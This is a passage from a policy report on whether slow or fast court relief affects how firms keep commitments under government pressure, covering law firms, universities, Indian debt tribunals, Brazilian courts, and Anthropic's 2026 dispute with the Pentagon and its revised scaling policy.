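Brad Karp, then the chairman of Paul Weiss, explained the decision in an email to staff. Clients had told the firm they would leave because of the order. Karp wrote that winning in court would not stop clients from seeing the firm as "persona non grata with the Administration". Five days after the order, the firm had told a judge in New Jersey that one client had already dismissed it for this reason. Karp also complained that rival firms were trying to recruit its lawyers and clients.

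This fits the idea that some losses come at once and even a fast court cannot prevent them. A company planning a merger wants lawyers whom regulators will deal with willingly. A judge can order an agency to let a firm's lawyers into the building, but the company may still doubt that officials will treat them fairly, and it can hire another firm the same day.

Karp gave another reason, writing that the firm could not survive "a protracted dispute with the Administration". A temporary order would have suspended the measures within days but left the dispute running, perhaps for years. For a firm whose clients dislike uncertainty, when the dispute ends may matter more than when the first court order comes.

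Differences in the firms' clients may help explain why some fought. Susman Godfrey does only litigation, while many of the firms that settled earn much of their income from mergers and finance. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that small firms feared retribution less than some large firms did and took on an outsize share of cases against the administration.

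But exposure to government contractors did not by itself determine whether a firm sued. Perkins Coie's fifteen largest clients all held federal contracts or subcontracts, and together they provided almost a quarter of its revenue (Howell, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*), or roughly $300 million a year based on its 2024 revenue of about $1.26 billion. The firm had as much reason as anyone to fear losing clients, yet it sued within five days.

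The deals also cost the firms little money. Paul Weiss pledged $40 million of work, about 1.5% of its 2024 revenue of roughly $2.6 billion, and could spread that work over the President's term. At that price, a firm may give in to avoid even a small chance of serious harm. The main thing the firms gave up was their reputation for independence, which is hard to price and which some partners may not have valued highly.

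Early loss of clients therefore explains the settlements better than slow courts do, though the low price of a deal and the fear of a long dispute probably contributed. Quick relief may still have mattered. When Judge Richard Leon granted WilmerHale emergency relief, he wrote that the firm faced "crippling losses" and that its survival was at stake. If he was right, a wait of several months might have forced that firm to settle too. The orders show that fast relief was not enough to make most firms hold out, but since relief was never slow, we can't tell from them how many firms would have fought if it had been.

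### What happened to the two groups afterwards

By June 2025, eleven companies, including Oracle, Morgan Stanley, Microsoft and McDonald's, were reportedly moving work to the firms that had fought or away from those that had settled. Several prominent litigators left Paul Weiss to start their own firm. These reactions made settling more damaging than it had looked in March, but they came too late to influence the firms that had already signed.

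Howell doubted that the deals had made the firms safe, because their published terms seemed "only to forestall, rather than eliminate" the threat of an order. In late April the President told the attorney general to arrange free legal help for police officers accused of misconduct, and lawyers at several firms suspected that the work they had pledged would be used for this. Masnick (2026), in *paul weiss*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, wrote in July 2026 that the deals were now causing conflict with the President, although it was unclear how much of the promised work anyone had done. Masnick also reported that the legal commentator David Lat thought the firms that settled had not fared so badly.

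The effect on other firms is more relevant to credibility. By the end of June 2025, judges had struck down all four of the orders that firms had challenged, but these quick victories apparently did not reassure the rest of the profession. A month later, Reuters looked at the websites of the 50 highest-earning American firms and found that 46 had removed or edited material about diversity and 17 had changed how they described free legal work in areas such as immigration. Reuters also reviewed court records and found a sharp drop in large firms challenging government policy.

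Part of that change had other causes. In March, a federal employment agency had demanded information about diversity programmes from twenty law firms, and many companies outside the legal industry were rewriting similar pages. Those causes do not explain the fall in lawsuits as well. Reuters also reported that Skadden and Milbank, which had signed deals, later joined efforts to challenge the administration, so signing a deal did not always end a firm's willingness to oppose the government.

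A firm that had not sued had little legal protection. In May 2025, Judge Howell confirmed that her permanent injunction covered only Perkins Coie.

### The appeals

The government appealed all four rulings in the summer of 2025. Ulle, Chen and Vandergriff (2025) record in *Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr LLP v. Executive Office* that a government shutdown interrupted the timetable that autumn. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department asked to drop the appeals, but it reversed itself the next day without explanation, and the D.C. Circuit let it continue. Thompson (2026) reports in *US presidency* that critics saw the appeal as a way to maintain a "chilling effect" on lawyers. A government can keep up some pressure by continuing to defend a penalty in court, even while an injunction stops it from enforcing it.

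The government's main argument is about the limits of judicial power. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s DOJ Defends Lawyer Sanctions Ahead of Court Appearance* reports that the government accused the four judges of overstepping and the firms of giving too little attention to whether a court could hear their claims. The argument is strongest for security clearances, where the President has wide discretion and judges know little about the risks. It is a much weaker justification for making contractors disclose which law firm they use.

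Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) describes the appeals hearing before three judges on 14 May 2026. The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said the President had "shouted from the rooftops" partly to get other firms to make deals. Clement was arguing for one side, but the dates of the deals support him. Two of the judges asked whether the government's reasoning would let a president deny clearances to a group he disliked, or on grounds of race. The third, Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority against Anthropic, questioned whether precedent allowed the court to decide the clearance dispute.

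Observers expected a ruling within weeks. The Clearinghouse still listed the Perkins Coie case as ongoing when it last updated its record on 28 July. By then Perkins Coie had merged with Ashurst, a London firm, under an agreement made in late 2025. Large law firms merge for many reasons, and nobody has shown that the order caused this merger.

### Harvard and Columbia

Two universities faced a similar choice over research money. On 7 March 2025 the administration cancelled about $400 million of grants and contracts with Columbia University, which it accused of failing to protect Jewish students from harassment. A week later it sent Columbia a list of changes it wanted before discussing the money. Columbia accepted most of them on 21 March. It restricted masks at protests, hired officers who could make arrests and appointed a senior official to review its teaching on the Middle East.

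The government did not return the money, and that spring it froze more of Columbia's research funding. In May the university laid off about 180 people who had been paid from the cancelled grants. On 23 July Columbia agreed to pay the government $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle claims by Jewish employees, and to accept an independent monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing. In return, the government restored most of the grants and let the university compete for new ones.

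On 11 April the government sent Harvard a longer list of demands, which included outside audits of the range of political views among staff and students. The university's president, Alan Garber, rejected the demands on 14 April, and within hours the administration froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts. Harvard sued a week later, seeking a quick final ruling on the research money rather than interim relief.

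That ruling came on 3 September, 142 days after the freeze. In *President and Fellows of Harvard College v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), Judge Allison Burroughs held that the government had retaliated against Harvard for its speech and had skipped the steps that civil rights law requires before cutting off funds, such as a hearing. She accepted that Harvard had a problem with antisemitism and should have dealt with it better, but she saw little connection between that problem and the medical and scientific research that lost funding.

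The two universities waited almost equally long to get money back. Columbia settled 138 days after losing its grants, but Harvard did not give in during the summer, which suggests that slow relief was not the main thing that broke resistance. Harvard had more money to draw on, with an endowment of about $53 billion compared with Columbia's $15 billion or so. Donors restrict how a university can spend most of its endowment, but Harvard still found $250 million of its own money to keep research going. It ended the financial year in June with an operating deficit of $113 million, which it could afford.

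Claire Shipman, Columbia's acting president, gave reasons for settling that had little to do with the speed of the courts. She thought the university might well win in court in the short term but would suffer worse damage later. It could lose future federal grants, its accreditation, or the visas of thousands of foreign students. A judge who restored the cancelled grants could not have guaranteed against these losses. Like Paul Weiss, Columbia was trying to end the whole conflict.

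Harvard soon faced several of the dangers that Shipman described. In May the Department of Homeland Security revoked Harvard's right to enrol foreign students, and a judge suspended the revocation the next day. In June the President barred new foreign students from coming to Harvard, and the same judge blocked that order. Most of Harvard's research funding resumed, but its court victory did not end the dispute. The government appealed the funding ruling in December, and in February 2026 the President said he wanted $1 billion from the university.

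Conceding, the other option, did not bring Columbia quick relief. It gave in within two weeks, then spent four more months without most of the money before paying $221 million. Harvard rejected its own list of demands 24 days after Columbia had accepted most of the demands it faced, so Harvard had already seen that agreeing might not bring relief.

Other universities continued to settle after Harvard won. In November 2025 Cornell agreed to spend $60 million, half on payments to the government and half on agricultural research, and Northwestern agreed to pay $75 million. They had some reason to doubt they would do as well as Harvard in court. In August the Supreme Court had sent some disputes over cancelled grants to the Court of Federal Claims, and nobody knew whether the ruling for Harvard would survive an appeal.

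An organisation that settles can also leave others without a remedy. Two unions of academics sued over Columbia's lost grants, but a federal judge in New York dismissed their case in June 2025 because they had no right to sue over the university's money. The University of California did not sue either, but its employees did, and they had more success. In November Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case, barred the administration from using funding cuts and a demand for more than a billion dollars to force changes at the university.

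### Who chooses to fight

The comparison covers only a handful of organisations, and each chose whether to sue. An organisation with large reserves, loyal clients and a strong legal case is more likely both to sue and to survive a long wait. So even if most of those that sued did well, the ones that settled might not have done well by suing.

Even the share of firms that fought depends on which firms one counts. Of the five firms that faced an executive order, four sued (80%). If one includes the eight firms that settled before receiving an order, four of 13 sued (31%). Most large firms neither sued nor settled, because the President never singled them out. The firms most willing to settle could do so before he issued an order, so those that received one were probably more willing to fight than average.

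Universities and law firms also differ from AI developers in ways that could change the result in either direction. An AI developer's customers can switch models in weeks, while students can't easily move to another university in the middle of a term. But Harvard depended on the government for research money, whereas Anthropic earned most of its revenue elsewhere. The government also needed Claude in a way it did not need any one law firm, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power.

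### Debt tribunals in India

Economists can measure the effect of court speed more precisely when a reform makes some courts faster than others. In *Legal Reform and Loan Repayment* (2009), the economist Sujata Visaria studied tribunals that India created under a 1993 law to help banks recover unpaid loans. Ordinary civil courts could take many years to decide such cases. The tribunals used simpler procedures and aimed to decide them within six months.

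The tribunals took only claims above one million rupees, so smaller loans stayed in the ordinary courts. They also opened in different states in different years, partly because a legal challenge interrupted the programme. Visaria could therefore use a large Indian bank's records to compare large loans with small ones, before and after a tribunal opened in the borrower's state, and separate the reform's effect from other changes in the economy.

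Suppose, for example, that borrowers pay 30% of instalments late on both large and small loans. After a tribunal opens, the figure falls to 20% for large loans and 28% for small ones. The small loans suggest that late payment would have fallen by two percentage points anyway, so the tribunal's effect is the other eight points.

Visaria found that the tribunals reduced late repayment by 28%. Within the same loan, borrowers were also more likely to pay an instalment on time if it fell due after the tribunal had opened. They had signed before the reform, so the bank could not have produced this result by choosing more reliable borrowers. Interest rates on new large loans fell by one to two percentage points.

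Of this evidence, the fall in interest rates comes closest to measuring credibility, because a bank charges less interest when it thinks a borrower is more likely to repay. Faster courts therefore seem to have made people keep their promises more often and led an informed outsider, the lender, to trust those promises more.

However, the tribunals punished people who broke their promises, whereas in the Anthropic dispute a company wanted a court to protect it from punishment for keeping one. Fast tribunals can make a borrower's promise more credible because a borrower who knows that the bank can sue quickly no longer benefits from stalling. Quick court protection against an agency can also make a company's promise more credible, because the company expects to lose less by keeping it, but the company can still drop the promise whenever it likes.

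In a later study, *The Distributive Impact of Reforms in Credit Enforcement* (2012), Ulf von Lilienfeld-Toal, Dilip Mookherjee and Visaria found that faster enforcement through the same tribunals increased lending to wealthier firms but reduced it for small ones. Banks had a limited amount to lend, and the reform made firms with more assets more attractive borrowers. Legal protection for AI companies could similarly favor the largest developers if only they could afford to use it.

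### Crowded courts in Brazil

Brazil's experience shows how slow courts can weaken a good law. Before 2005, bankruptcies in Brazil took about ten years on average and creditors recovered almost nothing, according to the World Bank. A new law that year put secured creditors, who hold a claim on particular property, ahead of the tax authorities when a bankrupt firm's assets were divided. Workers' claims still came first, up to a limit.

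The law changed on the same day everywhere, but some courts had much larger backlogs than others. In *Court Enforcement, Bank Loans, and Firm Investment* (2016), Jacopo Ponticelli and Leonardo Alencar measured the number of pending cases per judge and compared manufacturing firms in different municipalities. Where backlogs were smaller, firms took out more secured loans after the reform, and their investment and output grew more.

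Crowded courts might be more common where business was already doing badly, so Ponticelli and Alencar used state rules about which municipalities could have their own court. Municipalities that were too small had to send their cases to a neighbour, so a court surrounded by them was likely to be crowded for reasons that had little to do with its own local economy. When they relied only on this source of crowding, the results were in the same direction.

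The study suggests that a stronger legal right is worth less when courts are slow to enforce it. A company with an excellent claim against an unlawful designation may be in the same position as a Brazilian creditor with first claim on a factory that the court will take years to sell. The size of the effect does not carry over, because Ponticelli and Alencar studied disputes between private parties, where the court could eventually hand over money or property, and the delays were far longer than any Anthropic has faced.

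### Swift or certain punishment

Criminologists have long asked whether punishment deters people more when it is certain, severe or swift. Daniel Nagin and Greg Pogarsky tested all three in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats into a Model of General Deterrence* (2001). They asked 252 university students whether they would drive home after drinking, and compared the answers with how certain, severe and swift the punishment would be.

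Students were less willing to drive when punishment was more certain or more severe, and certainty deterred them much more reliably. How soon the punishment came made no detectable difference, possibly because people dread waiting for a punishment, which offsets the appeal of putting it off.

The students also worried about the other consequences of a conviction, such as what people would think of them, at least as much as about the legal penalty. Similarly, much of the damage to the law firms and Anthropic came from clients' reactions to an official measure rather than from the measure itself.

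Students answering a survey about an imagined evening are in a very different position from a board of directors facing an ultimatum. The finding about speed also concerns delay before a penalty begins, when a student who will lose a driving licence in six months can still drive. A company that waits six months to win its case against an administrative penalty is already under that penalty and loses customers every week. The study therefore gives no reason to think that delay is harmless to a company in that position.

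This evidence may apply more to the officials who impose such penalties. Like the students, they can carry on until a judgment arrives, and a defeat in court would come months or years after they acted. If officials think as the students did, greater certainty of losing would deter unlawful penalties more than quicker rulings would.

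## Did the pressure of 2026 change what AI companies promise?

After 27 February, every AI company that sold to the American military knew it could face penalties for refusing to allow "all lawful uses". By May, eight companies had accepted some version of that standard for classified work, while Anthropic still refused. These agreements are weaker evidence that the penalties worked than they seem, because at least one of the eight companies had agreed before the penalties began, and a company can change its contracts without changing its published policy or its behaviour.

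### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic had already loosened its rules a good deal before the dispute became public. By January 2026, its usage policy for the Department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic kept the two remaining usage limits through five weeks without court protection and after the D.C. Circuit refused a stay. At the end of April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab without a Pentagon deal. In October, Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court.

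Some officials apparently hoped that the military's new deals with Anthropic's competitors would push the company to drop its reservations. Democratic senator Warren (2026) cited a press report to this effect in a July letter to Hegseth about the military's AI contracts.

Anthropic did help the government in other ways. In April it announced Mythos, a new model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials before releasing the model outside the company, and gave national security customers free help securing critical software. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. A company under pressure may offer such help instead of giving up its limits, but Anthropic might have done the same without any dispute.

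### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day the bans on Anthropic began. Four days earlier, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) had quoted a source who said the two sides were "not close to getting a deal", although the Pentagon had revived the talks "with a new sense of urgency". The threat to Anthropic probably sped up the deal, but not necessarily because OpenAI was afraid. OpenAI had a strong bargaining position because the Department was about to lose the only AI model on its classified systems.

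OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic's two limits largely overlap with the first two. The contract wording OpenAI published is looser than the red lines. The Department may use the model "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control.

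That clause forbids only what other rules already forbid. As Warren pointed out, no law bans the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and the Department's own directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". OpenAI had already answered this kind of objection by saying that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was made, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording supports this claim for the directive, which it cites by date, but it gives no date for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that requires human control.

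OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and send engineers with security clearances to work alongside the government. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model installed on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. If these controls work as described, OpenAI can detect a breach of its limits, whereas Anthropic cannot see how the Department uses Claude. But a model in the cloud could still help choose targets for a weapon controlled by other software. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in his leaked memo, though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken over his company's work.

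On 2 March, after criticism of the surveillance terms, OpenAI published additional wording under which the Department would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Department, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement.

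The ban on tracking people with purchased data matters because the military regularly buys such data, and Anthropic had argued that the law did not account for what AI could do with it. If the new wording is binding, OpenAI got part of what Anthropic had asked for, three days after the government punished Anthropic. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that collects Americans' data incidentally. The wording may also not have been final, since SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) noted a report on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revised agreement.

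In this case, public criticism strengthened a promise within days of the penalty. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and that every AI lab should be offered the same terms. Warren later asked Hegseth whether the Department had offered other companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. If it did, its objection to Anthropic can't have been only about the limits.

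### What Google, xAI and the others accepted

Elon Musk's xAI accepted "all lawful use" before Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, so the February penalties can't explain its decision. The Department was already threatening Anthropic by then, but xAI may simply have had no objection to the standard.

Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon two months after the bans. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, citing The Information, says the agreement covers "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over how the military uses its models. Both sides reportedly agree that the military should not use the technology for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". That condition could be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the wording might permit domestic mass surveillance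 as long as people oversee it.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for either purpose without appropriate human oversight.

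In one respect, Google acted more strictly than its contract required. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. But outsiders may never hear of such decisions, and a new manager can reverse them without changing the contract.

Google staff had less influence than in 2018, when protests helped end the company's work on Project Maven. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says that more than 560 employees published a letter urging Google to refuse such a deal, hours before news of the agreement broke.

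| Company | Public position | Known contract wording | Known practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Both limits in its usage policy for the Department | Refused a new agreement without them |
| OpenAI | No directing of autonomous weapons, mass domestic surveillance or high-stakes automated decisions | "All lawful purposes", with limits tied largely to existing rules, and extra wording on surveillance | Says it supplies models only through the cloud and runs its own safety filters |
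| Google | Neither use without appropriate human oversight | "Any lawful government purpose", with both limits reportedly stated but no veto | Left a drone-swarm contest after an ethics review |

All three companies still state similar red lines in public, but their contracts differ much more. OpenAI and Google rely mostly on existing law to limit the military. Their red lines are therefore largely untested, because neither company has to refuse anything until the Department wants to do something lawful that the company has said it opposes.

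Slow court relief does not explain Google's decision well. When Google signed, the San Francisco injunction had already protected Anthropic for almost four weeks. Google still faced legal risk, because it could not rely on that order and the D.C. Circuit had just refused a stay. But the New York Times had reported in February that Google was "close" to a deal on classified work, although a defence official disputed that Google was much closer to a deal than OpenAI.

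On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced terms for "lawful operational use" with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department said it wanted to avoid being locked in to one supplier, a sensible aim after its experience with Claude. The agreements do not show that all eight companies abandoned promises. Nvidia mainly makes chips, for instance, and Reflection had not publicly released a model. A company may also accept the standard willingly because it thinks elected governments should decide how an army fights.

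Measuring the effect of the penalties requires comparing the contracts from before and after February, which the Department had not released when Warren wrote in July. She asked for the full terms, any changes proposed during negotiations, and the names of companies that had failed to reach a deal. Those names might reveal other suppliers that had quietly refused.

### Evidence of chilling

Two groups told the courts that the penalties were frightening people outside Anthropic. One group, made up of four trade associations whose members include many government contractors, filed TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit in April. The associations warned that technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. They argued that the safeguards in purchasing law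 would protect nobody if an agency could turn a disagreement over contract terms into a finding about national security.

The associations were more specific about the burden of complying. Their members had spent weeks trying to work out what officials' social media posts required. Some companies had used Claude to write code that they could no longer separate from the rest of their products, or even identify. A contractor had to check whether any of its work for the Department involved Claude, not just whether it was selling Claude to the Department.

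These costs give contractors a reason to avoid suppliers that might quarrel with the government, and give suppliers a reason to avoid such quarrels. But the associations were predicting what companies would do, and named none that had dropped a safety commitment. A company that considers the government too risky a customer might instead stop selling to it and keep all its limits. The military would then lose a supplier, and outsiders would lose a chance to see whether the company was serious about those limits.

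The second group, 38 employees of major AI companies, told the San Francisco court that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could be misused. Judge Lin quoted both briefs when she found that the penalties would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. She did not have to count the people who had actually stopped speaking to reach that finding.

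Both groups were trying to persuade a court to rule for Anthropic, and the associations had a commercial interest in limiting officials' power over contractors. The employees' brief also somewhat undercuts its own claim, since 38 people were willing to criticise the government in public. They may have felt freer to speak than their employers did because the penalties were aimed at companies. A manager with contracts to protect may keep quiet about concerns that an engineer will raise in a signed letter.

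### Did refusing pay?

If refusing the Department made money for Anthropic, other companies would have less reason to fear doing the same. The D.C. Circuit took this possibility seriously in April, citing Claude's rise in the App Store and quoting a trade journalist who thought the lost $200 million might be "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years".

Judge Lin gave little weight to Anthropic's higher valuation or to reports of its growing revenue between April and June, because her injunction was already protecting the company.

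Investors were not put off. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, the month Hegseth confirmed the section 4713 designation, according to Fortune (2026). It went public on 19 November. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the first day's closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The Department's agreement was worth at most $200 million, about 0.01% of that.

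Lin's objection applies to only part of this evidence. Her orders had blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, so the share price shows little about what those measures would have done if they had stayed in force. But the section 4713 designation had been in force for more than eight months, and a federal appeals court had upheld it. Investors who knew this still valued the company extremely highly. Anthropic therefore seems to have been able to bear the narrower penalty.

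It is much harder to tell whether refusing raised Anthropic's value, because demand for AI was growing quickly and Anthropic had strong products to sell. It might have been worth even more without the designation. Even if refusing did help Anthropic, it might help later companies less, because the first company to refuse the Pentagon gets more attention than the fifth.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

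On 24 February, the day Hegseth gave his ultimatum, Anthropic abandoned a different promise, which it had made in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Anthropic had described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. If the company could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would have to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy no longer includes this unilateral commitment.

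Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they would help someone build a weapon. By the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the protections future models might need would be very hard, perhaps impossible, for a company to provide alone.

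Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states the argument about competition most clearly. If one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which is close to Schelling's idea of a commitment device.

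Anthropic did not give up every promise to delay. Under version 3.0, it will hold back a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

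Neither promise applies in the situation that worries critics most, a close race in which some developers are careless. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as an admission that Anthropic will keep pace with its competitors even if a release is unsafe.

Williams and Freund are less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that the old promise allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened this to cover a competitor that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. By this report's definition, the promise was less credible to informed outsiders than its wording suggested, so dropping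 it changed their expectations less than it would have changed a casual reader's.

They also argue that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into very expensive precautions or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. A promise that is too expensive to keep can make the promiser's own tests less trustworthy. Version 3.0 requires regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. These may be more candid because less depends on them, but the company still largely judges itself.

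### Competition or the state?

Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon in its published reasons for the new policy. It rewrote the policy comprehensively and released it with a first risk report and a plan for future safety work, so it had probably started the rewrite well before the ultimatum. Its stated reasons may still be incomplete, because a company looks better if it blames reckless competitors than if it admits to wanting more revenue.

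If the stated reasons are broadly true, competition led Anthropic in February to give up its promise to pause, although no official had demanded that. The company kept its usage limits even when officials threatened its business. Slow courts did not contribute to the decision about pausing, since no court order could have stopped competitors from building stronger models.

The two promises differ too much to show whether competition is generally the stronger force. Keeping the usage limits cost Anthropic one customer's business and put some of its other revenue at risk. With a long pause, it could have lost its place among the leading developers, and nearly everything else with it. The usage limits were also in an agreement with a customer who would notice any change, whereas Anthropic could rewrite the scaling policy with its own board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps oversee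 the company. It published three further versions of the policy by 26 May. The revisions may not have weakened the policy, but they show how easily a company can change such a promise.

Competition also adds to government pressure, since the threat to drop Claude depended on other suppliers taking over its work. Faster courts would remove only part of that pressure, because an injunction can protect a company from a designation but can't stop the government from switching to a competitor that accepts its terms.

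### The November statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

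The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. These critics did not think that refusing the Pentagon at great risk made up for dropping those commitments. This fits the idea that people judge each commitment separately, according to what might tempt a company to break it. Standing up to the government does not show that a company would pause while its competitors carry on.

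A list of signatures is a rough measure of credibility. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing. The organisers also chose a moment when the statement would get attention, and the signers did not say how likely they thought Anthropic was to keep any particular promise.

Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had always been open about both the benefits and the risks of AI. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and the scaling policy. That is a fair defence of its present safeguards, but it does less to reassure someone who worries that Anthropic will change the policy again when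 competition gets tougher.

In June, AI researchers were angry that Anthropic had at first obscured when it was applying safeguards in a new model, Fable 5, Fortune reported. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The episode partly supports the Department's concern about changes customers cannot see, but it is not evidence that Anthropic tampered with a military model.

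### What a smaller company would face

Anthropic had advantages that few suppliers share. Officials were discussing uses for Mythos with Anthropic within weeks of calling the company a national security risk, and the NSA had reportedly begun to use the model. The D.C. Circuit accepted twelve outside briefs on the stay request alone, from groups as different as retired military officers and Catholic theologians. A little-known supplier of specialised software probably wouldn't keep the government's interest or attract as many allies.

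Another company might also depend much more on defence work. Anthropic had predicted that it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. At that rate, a company that earns 5% of its revenue from such customers would lose 2.5 to 5% of its total revenue, while one that earns 80% from them would lose 40 to 80% and might not survive until a judge ruled.

The second company could accept "all lawful uses" in its first contract and never publish a limit, so it may never appear in a study of broken promises. Anthropic's resistance shows that a rich and famous company can hold out through months of litigation, but it doesn't show how many smaller companies decided in 2026 that the promise was too risky to make.

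## Which changes in law or contract would make such promises easier to keep?

A reform could shorten a company's wait for a court, improve its chance of winning, repay its losses, reduce the damage done on the first day, or make losing more expensive for the government. The single-company model gives a rough idea of how much some of these changes matter. In its seven-month example, holding out costs the company $1,570 million, more than the $1,400 million the promise is worth, so the company gives in. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time by an invented amount.

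| Reform | Quantity it changes | Cost of holding out ($m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,570 | Gives in |
| A month's notice, which the company uses to prepare its case | Delay falls from 7 months to 6 | 1,500 | Gives in |
| Automatic 100-day suspension | Delay falls from 7 months to about 3.7 | 1,340 | Holds |
| Compensation for half the losses if the company wins | Share repaid rises from 0 to 50% | 1,325 | Holds |
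| Narrower definition of supply-chain risk | Chance of winning rises from 70% to 80% | 1,280 | Holds |
| Less dependence on military customers | Monthly loss falls from 100 to 80 | 1,256 | Holds |

### A hearing before the exclusion

Congress could put a time limit on the urgency exception in section 4713, which Hegseth used to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it. For instance, an urgent exclusion might lapse after 30 days unless the agency had disclosed its reasons, heard the supplier and made a new decision. Under that rule, the section 4713 designation would have lapsed in early April, because Hegseth did not finish reconsidering it until June.

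A month's notice does little for the company in the example unless the hearing changes officials' minds. If the agency dropped one threat in ten, the average cost of holding out would fall to $1,350 million and the company would keep its promise. But if the agency dropped only threats the company would have beaten in court anyway, the cost would fall only to $1,440 million. Officials who have just issued an ultimatum are unlikely to be persuaded by the company that rejected it, so the decision would have to go to someone who was not involved in the contract talks.

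The confidential notice that section 4713 normally requires could help more, but it would have protected Anthropic only if Congress had also barred officials from announcing a designation in advance, as Hegseth did on X. With such a bar, however, voters would learn less about a serious dispute between the government and a company it depends on.

### An automatic pause

The automatic pause in ordinary bid protests comes from the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. If a bidder protests to the GAO before the agency awards the contract, the agency generally has to delay the award. After an award, the agency must stop the winner's work if the GAO notifies it of the protest within ten days of the award or five days of a required debriefing, whichever is later. The GAO then has 100 days to decide.

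The agency can override the pause if a senior purchasing official finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances do not allow the agency to wait. After an award, the official can instead find that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States. The protester can ask the Court of Federal Claims to review either finding.

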